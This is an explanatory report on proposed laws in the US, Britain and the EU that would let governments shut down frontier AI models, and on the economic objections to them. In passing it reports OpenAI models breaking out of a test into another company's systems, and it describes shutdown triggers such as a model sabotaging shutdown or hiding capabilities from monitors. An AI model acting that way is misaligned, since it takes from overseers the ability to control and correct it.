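# Economic objections to laws that let governments shut down frontier AI

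## What would shutdown and emergency-power laws let a government do?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that the developer sets by training the model on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The developer then loads the parameters onto servers in data centres, and customers send the model questions and tasks over the internet. Laws mostly identify frontier AI by the amount of computing used in training, the cost of that computing or the developer's revenue.

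Whoever controls the servers that run an AI model can turn it off. In 2026 legislators in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would require companies to keep that ability, or would let a minister order its use in an emergency. The European Union already has a related power. Opponents object that such laws would deter investment, discourage research, disrupt customers and push development abroad. The strength of those objections depends on what each law would let a government do, and the laws differ much more than their common nickname, "kill switch", suggests.

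### Duties, orders and what an order can stop

A shutdown duty is a legal obligation on a developer or data centre to keep a working means of stopping an AI system. A shutdown order is a government command to suspend or restrict a particular system, model or data centre. A law can include either without the other. Companies that have a shutdown duty pay ongoing costs for engineering, staff and drills, whether or not an emergency comes. An order has no direct cost until a minister gives it, but it may then cost a great deal.

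An order can apply to deployment, internal use or training. Deployment means offering a model to others, so suspending it cuts off paying customers and whatever they have built on the model. Internal use means running the model inside the company, for instance to write its software or help with its research, often before any customer has seen it. Training means building the model. Halting it doesn't interrupt service to customers, but it leaves expensive chips idle and delays the next model.

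Shutdown orders are less effective against open-weight models. Developers publish the parameters of these models so that anyone can run a copy, and an order to the developer doesn't stop copies that other people are running.

### The sponsors' reasons

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. In a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Lieu warned that AI systems "can go rogue, behave in extremely dangerous ways" and resist human intervention. He wanted the federal government to have clear authority and a process for shutting such systems down. Moran said that AI will and should keep advancing, and that stewardship means people keep the capability to control what they build. The bill came days after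 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, made a narrower point in the same article. He said no law now guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can stop one that malfunctions. This supports requiring companies to be able to shut down their models more than it supports letting the government order a shutdown.

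In Britain the campaign group ControlAI backed a similar proposal. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, said ministers could step in when attackers use British data centres to conduct cyberattacks, or when ministers have reason to believe that someone is developing "super-intelligent AI" on British soil. Miotti also argued that Britain is "not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug". Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* that members of the House of Lords who took up the idea wanted a "vital safety net".

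### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act to impose a duty on companies and provide for an order. The duty would require a company to be able to shut down its frontier models and the systems that use them, stop inference (the computing that produces a model's answers), end users' access, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. The sponsors' announcement, Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), also mentions throttling, which slows a system without stopping it. A company without these capabilities would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

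Two thresholds decide who has the duty. The first is that the computing used to develop the technology must be worth more than $100 million at current market prices, whatever the developer paid at the time. In August 2026 the median on-demand price for an hour on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, was about $3.38, and the chip performs about 400 trillion operations a second in a real training run. At those rates $100 million buys about 4 × 10^25 operations. It would buy close to 10^26 in the cheapest rental markets and less than 2 × 10^25 at the largest cloud companies' list prices. As computing gets cheaper, it takes more operations to reach the threshold, so a model that was once above it can fall below it, although the Department of Homeland Security would revise the definitions every year.

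The second threshold applies to the company, which must make such a model, or a system containing one, available to third parties and must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill has no rule for dividing revenue when a frontier model is only one part of a larger product, which matters to software firms such as Salesforce and Palantir. Meta might not be covered for now, since it earns little from selling access to its models. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, would not be covered because it offers no model to outsiders.

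The power to give an order arises only after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event count, provided that they happen outside structured testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- it conceals its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
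- its operators lose control of it.

Only one of the four requires physical or financial harm. A model that hid its abilities from a monitor could trigger the power without hurting anybody. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that deals with digital threats, would write the detailed rules on which incidents, models and companies the law covers.

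The company has 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, may then order any of the steps that the company must be able to take. Once the company confirms that it has complied, the department verifies this. The company can appeal within 48 hours, but the appeal goes to the Secretary who gave the order, who has five days to decide. The order stays in force during the appeal. The bill sets no date or procedure for ending a shutdown.

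A company that defied an order would face a penalty of $20 million a day. One that only just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its frontier models. The penalty would be about fifteen times that revenue, so the company would have no commercial reason to keep defying the order. For the largest developers, the penalty would be far smaller relative to revenue.

The order cannot cover training. Whether it can cover internal use is less clear, because the definition of a covered company depends on sales to outsiders but the definition of covered technology does not. On the natural reading, the Secretary could order OpenAI to stop using an unreleased model because OpenAI sells other models, but could not give the same order to a company that sells nothing.

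### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

On the same day, members of Congress introduced a second bill, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, which would create a general federal framework for frontier AI. It would require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, set up licences for outside auditors, and bar states from passing new laws on those subjects. Section 8 contains the emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's deployment, internal use or training.

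The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a model could cause, or materially contribute to, the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms: the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count. The drafters took this definition almost word for word from SB 53, a California transparency law, where it was not designed to trigger emergency powers.

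"Imminent" covers a risk that is present or impending, so the Secretary of Commerce could act before an accident, though the danger would have to be very large. The other bill would let Homeland Security respond to a much smaller event, but only after it had happened.

Orders come in two stages. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs a preliminary basis but no formal finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Before issuing one, the Secretary must offer the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent. A final order needs the formal finding and lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer could be under orders for 135 days before the first renewal. The written order must name the models, explain where the risk comes from, describe what the developer can do about it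 and set out the criteria for lifting the suspension. If the developer meets those criteria, or the risk passes, the Secretary must rescind the order.

During the provisional stage no court may intervene. The developer can ask for an administrative hearing, before an officer whom the Secretary designates.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone else who takes part in the suspended activity. By default, it also covers modified versions of the model and other models trained on it, so a customer who had adapted the model could lose the adapted version too. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day. Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully breaks it, or induces someone else to, risks a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to ten years in prison.

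Section 8 contains no explicit duty to shut down and no procedure for verifying that a developer has complied. It would also be the federal government's only means of suspending frontier AI on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another statute expressly refers to Section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act does not, so the two powers would conflict if Congress passed both as written. A one-line amendment would fix the conflict.

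### Britain's "last-resort powers"

The British proposal is a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends existing security rules for essential services to data centres and large technology suppliers. The Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026) tabled it in the House of Commons as amendment NC12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, with eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives, Plaid Cymru and the independent benches. The clause would allow ministers to create the power through regulations, and would leave much of the detail to those regulations.

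They would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life. Unlike the American definitions, this one gives no figures for deaths or damage.

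Turning off a building stops everything inside it, including training runs, copies of open-weight models and the work of customers who have nothing to do with AI. In that respect the British power is broader than either American one. But the trigger in Sobel's version is narrower than it looks, because an AI system counts as "used or deployed" only if a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom, or the operators of essential services, have access to it. A secret project to build a superintelligent system, one of Miotti's two examples, would not obviously qualify.

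Lord Clement-Jones tabled a revised version in the House of Lords, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) of 14 August. It covers an offending system that operates from a data centre, whether or not the public can use it. It still requires that a network be compromised, so the existence of a dangerous project would not be enough on its own.

Both versions would also require data centre operators to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, operators could reopen only when they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The Lords version puts the same requirements on "AI providers", meaning anyone who deploys an AI system on a substantial scale. Sobel's text left the penalties open, but the Lords version sets them at up to two years in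 prison, a fine, or both.

The offence is breaching these preparatory requirements. The minister could have premises closed and systems turned off directly, on a reasonable belief that someone has committed the offence or is about to. The High Court could then confirm, vary or cancel these measures and order compensation. The clause provides that remedy for enforcement action but does not mention the original shutdown direction, which a company would presumably have to challenge through ordinary judicial review. In the Lords version, the provisions on notice and the High Court also refer to the wrong subsections.

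Parliament would have a larger role than Congress would under the American bills. The minister would have to lay the direction and the reasons for it before Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. The direction would have no maximum duration, as in the AI Kill Switch Act.

### The European Commission's power

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Systemic risk is the Act's term for dangers that arise from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, under the timetable in Article 113.

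Article 93 is more a tool of market supervision than an emergency power. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of requesting a measure. Although the article calls the measure a "request", Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring one of up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

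The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to models that companies supply on the European market. The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches that market, so the Commission could not use Article 93 to halt a first training run. A recall in Europe would not oblige the provider to withdraw the model elsewhere. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations.

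| | AI Kill Switch Act (US) | FRONTIER Act, section 8 (US) | "Last-resort powers" clause (UK) | AI Act, Article 93 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State | European Commission |
| Trigger | A past incident: 10 deaths, $100 million damage, resistance to shutdown, concealment or loss of control | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion damage | AI-related compromise of a network that poses a catastrophic risk; no figures | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
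| What it can stop | Deployment; internal use at companies that also sell models (unclear); not training | Deployment, internal use and training | Whole data centres, including training there; widely available AI systems | Supply on the EU market |
| Duration | No limit | 45 days provisional, then renewable orders of 90 days | No limit; conditions for reopening | No limit |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours; decision in 5 days; no pause | Administrative hearing; no court review of a provisional order before the final one | High Court, for enforcement action | EU Court of Justice |
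| Penalty | $20 million a day; $2 million a day for lacking the means of shutdown | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Lords version: up to 2 years in prison, a fine or both, for breach of the duty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who is covered | Companies with at least $500 million revenue from models worth over $100 million in computing | Frontier developers, affiliates and other participants | Data centre operators; the Lords version adds AI providers | Providers of general-purpose AI models |
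| Status, early December 2026 | Bill before Congress | Bill before Congress | Amendment; government rejected the idea | In force since 2 August 2026 |

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

Neither American bill has become law. Among the states, California came closest to imposing a shutdown duty with SB 1047, which its governor vetoed in 2024. The federal government already has some power to restrict access to AI models. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to do this for two Anthropic models.

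British ministers have resisted the last-resort clause. The Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June, and Lord Clement-Jones tabled it again in August, which implies that the Bill reached the Lords without it. The government rejected the idea in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relayed a BBC report, the government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would achieve little if the same system remained available, or others developed it, elsewhere.

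Despite the refusal, ministers still wanted some powers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. On the same day, UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) set out a government proposal for "vendor-related directions". If using a particular vendor's goods or services creates a risk to national security, a minister could order a company that carries on an essential activity, or a supplier to such a company, not to use them or to disable them. The vendor could be anywhere in the world. Ministers could keep a direction secret, and in urgent cases could make the necessary regulations first and obtain Parliament's approval within 28 days.

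The amendments do not mention AI, but their wording does not exclude it. They apply to the customer, so a power company might have to stop using a particular model while the developer went on selling it to everyone else. This would partly suspend deployment in Britain's essential services without affecting the developer's internal use or training.

The government then turned to investigating incidents. On 12 October the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act beyond their instructions (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He announced a specialist team to respond to them and a review of how the Bill could better protect essential services. A government amendment followed on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*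 reports that it is meant to help the authorities find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and secondary legislation still to come.

Smith (2026), a critic of the new clause, reads it more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, arguing that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for refusal. Smith also argues that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, its developer could come under the law as a "critical supplier". Even on that reading, the clause covers inspection and testing, and neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown.

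Britain has no shutdown duty, only advice. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre recommends that organisations using AI agents keep an emergency means to "pull the plug". The Bill is in its last stages. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

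## What are the economic objections, and who makes them?

Opponents of shutdown laws make at least six separate claims about economic damage, though they often speak of it as if it were one thing. Different evidence would confirm or refute each claim.

### Six claims and how to test them

The most direct cost is the engineering, staff and drills that a shutdown duty requires. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would also make companies preserve forensic records of incidents, including a model's parameters, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This objection holds only if developers lack the necessary controls today and would have to spend a noticeable part of their revenue on them. That seems doubtful for companies that run models on servers they own or rent, since they already suspend accounts and retire old models.

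Some firms sell such controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or an entire company account. It controls agents, not a developer's whole fleet of servers, so it is only a rough guide to what a developer would pay. For scale, 20 engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that H.R. 9917 would cover.

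Critics also argue that attackers could exploit a shutdown switch. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article for CyberScoop, compares the switch with an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. The chip was built to let the government read messages, and researchers found a serious flaw in it a year later. O'Grady concedes that the comparison has limits, because the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a switch affects whether a system stays online. H.R. 9917 would also leave the switch with the company and give officials no access to it. A shutdown law therefore adds danger only through controls that the company would not otherwise have had. Britain's proposed secure line from data centres to the minister might be an example, since an impostor could use it to send a false order. Cases of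 attackers or insiders triggering a provider's own shutdown controls would support the objection.

The claim about investment concerns shutdown orders more than duties. Investors pay for chips and data centres long before the revenue arrives. If a government can suspend that revenue, they will want a higher return or put their money elsewhere. A government that means to use the power sparingly cannot easily promise that its successors will do the same, which economists call a commitment problem. Vague powers make this problem worse. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when they would be justified. If the claim is true, then when a bill advances, the companies it covers should lose value relative to others, lenders should charge them more, and builders of data centres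 should favour places without such a power.

These laws should be compared, though, with the current situation, in which governments can intervene in AI companies without them. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI criticises a federal intervention earlier in 2026 as a scramble that relied on authorities not designed for frontier AI and gave the company no due process, and it calls for legislation for that reason. Investors already face some risk of a shutdown, and a statute with clear limits could conceivably lower it.

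These laws could have a chilling effect on research, with people giving up lawful and useful work because they fear how officials might use their powers. For example, a developer might avoid testing whether a model conceals its abilities if finding that it does could lead to an order. The exemption for structured testing in H.R. 9917 partly addresses this concern. O'Grady attacks the exemption because the OpenAI incident that prompted the bill began in a test, but removing it would give researchers more to fear.

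Open-weight release is a harder case, because a company that must be able to stop every copy of a model cannot publish its weights. If shutdown laws discourage research and release, we would expect covered developers to publish fewer models and fewer studies of dangerous behaviour after a law passes, while developers below its thresholds continue as before.

Critics often conflate the claim that companies will move their training, staff or headquarters out of the government's reach with the claim that they will stay and lose customers to foreign rivals. Moving helps a company only if the law applies based on where it is located, not where it sells. Evidence would include data centres and company registrations shifting abroad after a law passed, and leakage, the share of the restricted activity that continues elsewhere. British ministers relied on a version of this argument when they rejected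 the "last-resort" clause.

If the bill drove customers away, the loss would show up in contracts. O'Grady asks which foreign government will want American AI agents knowing that their makers must keep a remote switch. Foreign governments were uneasy before the bill existed. On the day its sponsors introduced it, Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on US technology. The White House had caused that talk by abruptly restricting new models, which it did without a shutdown statute.

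Domestic customers would bear the cost of a shutdown order directly, and they would lose more the longer they took to switch to another model. O'Grady says AI agents are taking on essential work in banks, power grids and water systems. A shutdown would probably cause failed transactions, emergency spending and lost sales, though these losses would be small if customers had close substitutes. Customers might also keep a second supplier under contract, or staff who can still do the job by hand, and these precautions would cost money even if the government never issued an order.

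The remaining objection is that shutdown laws help large incumbents, because compliance has fixed costs that weigh more on small companies. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, quoted a remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". If that is true of shutdown laws, we would expect companies near a threshold to sell themselves or stop growing just below it, and the largest companies to gain market share.

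The revenue threshold in H.R. 9917 weakens this claim by sparing small companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, similarly defended that bill by saying it would apply only to a handful of companies and not to start-ups. Start-ups that build on those companies' models could still lose access to them. Most incumbents did not support such a law in California in 2024, although one would expect them to if such laws favoured incumbents.

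### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the bill that first brought all these claims into one debate. In its final form, it covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and report to the state. Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill* quotes the bill as also requiring "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before developers began training a covered model.

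The dispute about that duty came to centre on what counted as a full shutdown. On 1 July 2024 Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had criticised the bill, and said the duty applied only to models within the developer's control. The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied by letter on 2 August that the text was broader (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). As it then stood, the bill required developers to be able to shut down every covered model, and its words about control limited the duty only for derivatives, meaning copies and modified versions.

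Ramaswamy had a point, because read literally, the bill might have required developers to shut down published models on strangers' computers, which no developer can do. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, had gone further in an open letter with more than 140 companies, calling the switch a potential "de facto ban on open-source AI development", according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*.

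The legislature then wrote Wiener's assurance into the bill, so the best objection to its shutdown duty no longer applied by the time the bill reached the governor. The version passed at the end of August defined a full shutdown as halting the training of a covered model and stopping the models and derivatives the developer controlled. It also required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

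Ramaswamy's other objections to the switch were weaker. He argued that every model would need one, because developers had to install it before training and couldn't know in advance whether the finished model would be covered. But a company has to budget for a $100 million training run before it starts, so it should know. He also compared the switch to a backdoor in encryption that attackers could use as easily as regulators. He gave no example of such an attack on an AI model and didn't explain why a control over a company's own servers would work like a backdoor. From this comparison he concluded that developers would have to choose between vulnerable models and heavy fines, and would probably leave California instead.

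The fines were substantial. A first violation could cost 10 per cent of the price of the computing used in training, and later ones 30 per cent, or $10 million and $30 million for a model at the threshold. H.R. 9917 would fine a company without a working switch $2 million a day, which would reach those sums after five and fifteen days.

The kill switch section takes up about one of the letter's fourteen pages. Most of the letter and most of the public fight were about other parts of the bill.

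| Objection in 2024 | Who raised it | Part of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot stop copies they have released | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Shutdown duty |
| Attackers could use the switch | Andreessen Horowitz | Shutdown duty |
| Start-ups could suddenly lose a model they rely on | Andreessen Horowitz | Attorney General's power to seek a shutdown in court |
| Fear of prosecution would slow development | Andreessen Horowitz | Risk certificates signed under penalty of perjury |
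| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Y Combinator | Liability |
| Auditors have no agreed standards, and reports could expose secrets | Andreessen Horowitz | Audits and reporting |
| Thresholds would soon catch start-ups | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Scope |
| Companies would leave California | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | The whole bill; Andreessen Horowitz also blamed the shutdown duty |

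Wiener responded to concerns about start-ups by saying that the bill exempted models costing less than $100 million to train. Ramaswamy replied that even early-stage companies routinely spent more than that, but his evidence was that many had raised more than $100 million from investors, not that they had spent it on one model. He also counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, from Google, Meta and, by estimate, OpenAI, none of which was a small firm. The bill used that figure as its threshold for a covered model that someone had trained further, and its threshold for a new model was more than three times as high.

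He had a stronger case about modified models. The July text set no minimum cost for many changes to a covered model, so a small company that adapted one might have fallen under the law. The final bill exempted modifications that cost less than $10 million. Other August amendments removed the criminal penalty for perjury and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", the standard that West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California's contentious AI safety bill* (2024) describes.

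Wiener answered the objection that companies would leave by saying that San Francisco had "quickly" recovered after earlier predictions of decline and that Silicon Valley would remain important. Ramaswamy cited Tesla's and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's moves to Texas and a new Apple campus in North Carolina, none of which was a response to AI regulation. He added that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its rules, but withholding products from a market is different from moving laboratories.

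Other critics of SB 1047 were little concerned with its shutdown duty. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, argued that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying models. That objection would apply to most of the bill even without the shutdown duty. Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, worried that the bill would hurt small businesses and entrepreneurs.

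Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, supported it, according to Legal Dive. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the bill would slow progress and that regulation should be left to the federal government. After the amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". The Verge's *California AI safety bill 1047 vetoed Gavin Newsom* quotes both men. It also quotes the Chamber of Progress, which represents Amazon, Meta and Google, as warning that the law would "hamstring innovation".

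Nearly everyone had money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz had more than $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, including open-source ones. Google, Meta and OpenAI would have had to comply, and so would Anthropic and Musk's company if they trained models above the threshold. That makes Anthropic's and Musk's support harder to explain as simple self-interest, although a company that already spends heavily on safety may gain when the law makes its rivals do the same.

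Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions but overlook smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, which could give the public a false sense of security. He raised an economic concern when he warned about curtailing innovation, but he also rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not mention the shutdown duty. The veto is therefore poor evidence that economic objections to that duty persuaded him.

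Others made the economic argument for Newsom's veto. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate". Wiener said the veto left everyone less safe. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports both statements. Google, one of the largest technology companies, also thanked Newsom.

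### The argument in 2026

Since the two federal bills appeared, trade groups have argued more about audits and state laws than about shutdown. One example is NetChoice, which The New York Times' *The Tech Lobbying Group Helping to Broaden the First Amendment's Reach* describes as a lobby for Google, Meta and other large technology firms. In comments to the White House in October 2025, NetChoice (2025) attacked "heavy-handed, top-down mandates", which would presumably include a shutdown duty, and called the EU's AI Act stifling and paranoid. But when members of Congress released the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, NetChoice's policy director, Patrick Hedger, objected in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that its auditing and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets and private records.

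Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, has made the broadest economic case. He told a House subcommittee in September 2025 that European-style rules suffocate investment, that small firms suffer most, and that a patchwork of state laws would handicap the United States against China. He was arguing against state regulation, and wanted federal bodies to oversee the safety of frontier models. He said Congress could give them more authority and money. His testimony is compatible with a federal shutdown power, provided that it passed the strict cost-benefit analysis he also asked for. He drew part of his case from people who had fought SB 1047, citing an Andreessen Horowitz article that Ramaswamy had co-written about state AI laws.

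The Computer and Communications Industry Association has also concentrated on state laws. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) described the association's president, Matt Schruers, as the leader of industry's campaign for a single federal rulebook, a campaign that had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. TechNet, a network of technology executives, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as part of an evolving conversation, but neither endorsed nor opposed it and did not mention the emergency power.

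Opposition to H.R. 9917 itself has come from opinion writers. The title of the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) is a claim about safety more than cost. O'Grady objects on both grounds and, like Newsom before him, thinks company revenue and computing power are poor measures of danger. Opponents of a kill switch disagree about what would be cheaper. O'Grady would have Congress require adversarial testing and stronger security, and set clear rules on liability, but Ramaswamy's letter had attacked California's versions of all three as too expensive for start-ups.

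BBC's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave no immediate comment when asked about H.R. 9917. The month before, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake, and that he wanted more government policy on controlling development. Anthropic also asked Congress in June to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). Neither statement endorses giving ministers the power to order a shutdown. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public at the start of June, so it had reason to care about both its reputation for safety and its freedom to sell.

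The list of supporters that Congressman Ted Lieu published with the bill consists of advocacy groups and includes no frontier developer. Mark Beall, president of one of these groups, the AI Policy Network, argues the reverse of the economic objection. He said that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers their competitors cannot. This claim can also be tested, because if he is right, buyers in banking or health care should already pay more for systems with proven controls, and developers should need little compulsion to build them.

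Supporters of the FRONTIER Act have interests of their own. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists endorsements from think tanks, safety groups and organisations that promote independent verification of AI. The bill would create a good deal of work for verifiers. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also from her office, each of the largest developers would have to retain a verifier, which would have 72 hours to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. Firms that sell shutdown tools, such as MuleSoft, could also gain from a legal duty to have them.

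Companies have campaigned most openly against restrictions on open-weight models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July more than 20 companies, including Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged the Trump administration not to restrict access to such models. The companies argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models. The Little Tech Association, a new lobby of more than 200 start-ups and investors including Y Combinator, argued similarly against a possible ban on Chinese models. Both campaigns were about access to models, not emergency shutdown, but the same companies would have reason to resist any legal duty that made it impossible to publish a model's parameters. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and Andreessen Horowitz has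 invested in companies that publish them.

In the same month, more than 1,100 researchers and executives at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a petition asking governments to preserve an option to "buy time" if AI systems became too powerful to manage safely. They did not call for a pause or endorse either bill. Many of them presumably own shares in the companies that a slowdown would hurt.

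## What has it cost when governments did cut off an AI service?

No government has yet shut down an AI model under a law written for that purpose. But authorities in Washington, Rome and California have used other powers to take AI services away from the public, and economists and analysts have measured some of the losses.

### The US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. It was the first model of the company's most powerful class that anyone could use, and its safeguards blocked many requests for help with hacking. A limited group of organisations doing security work could use Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed.

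At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned the models off for everyone. The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes.

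The department acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides of a continuing dispute over how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the technique had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. The company complied, but objected to a narrow flaw being treated as grounds for recalling a product deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied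 that standard to everyone. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent statutory process.

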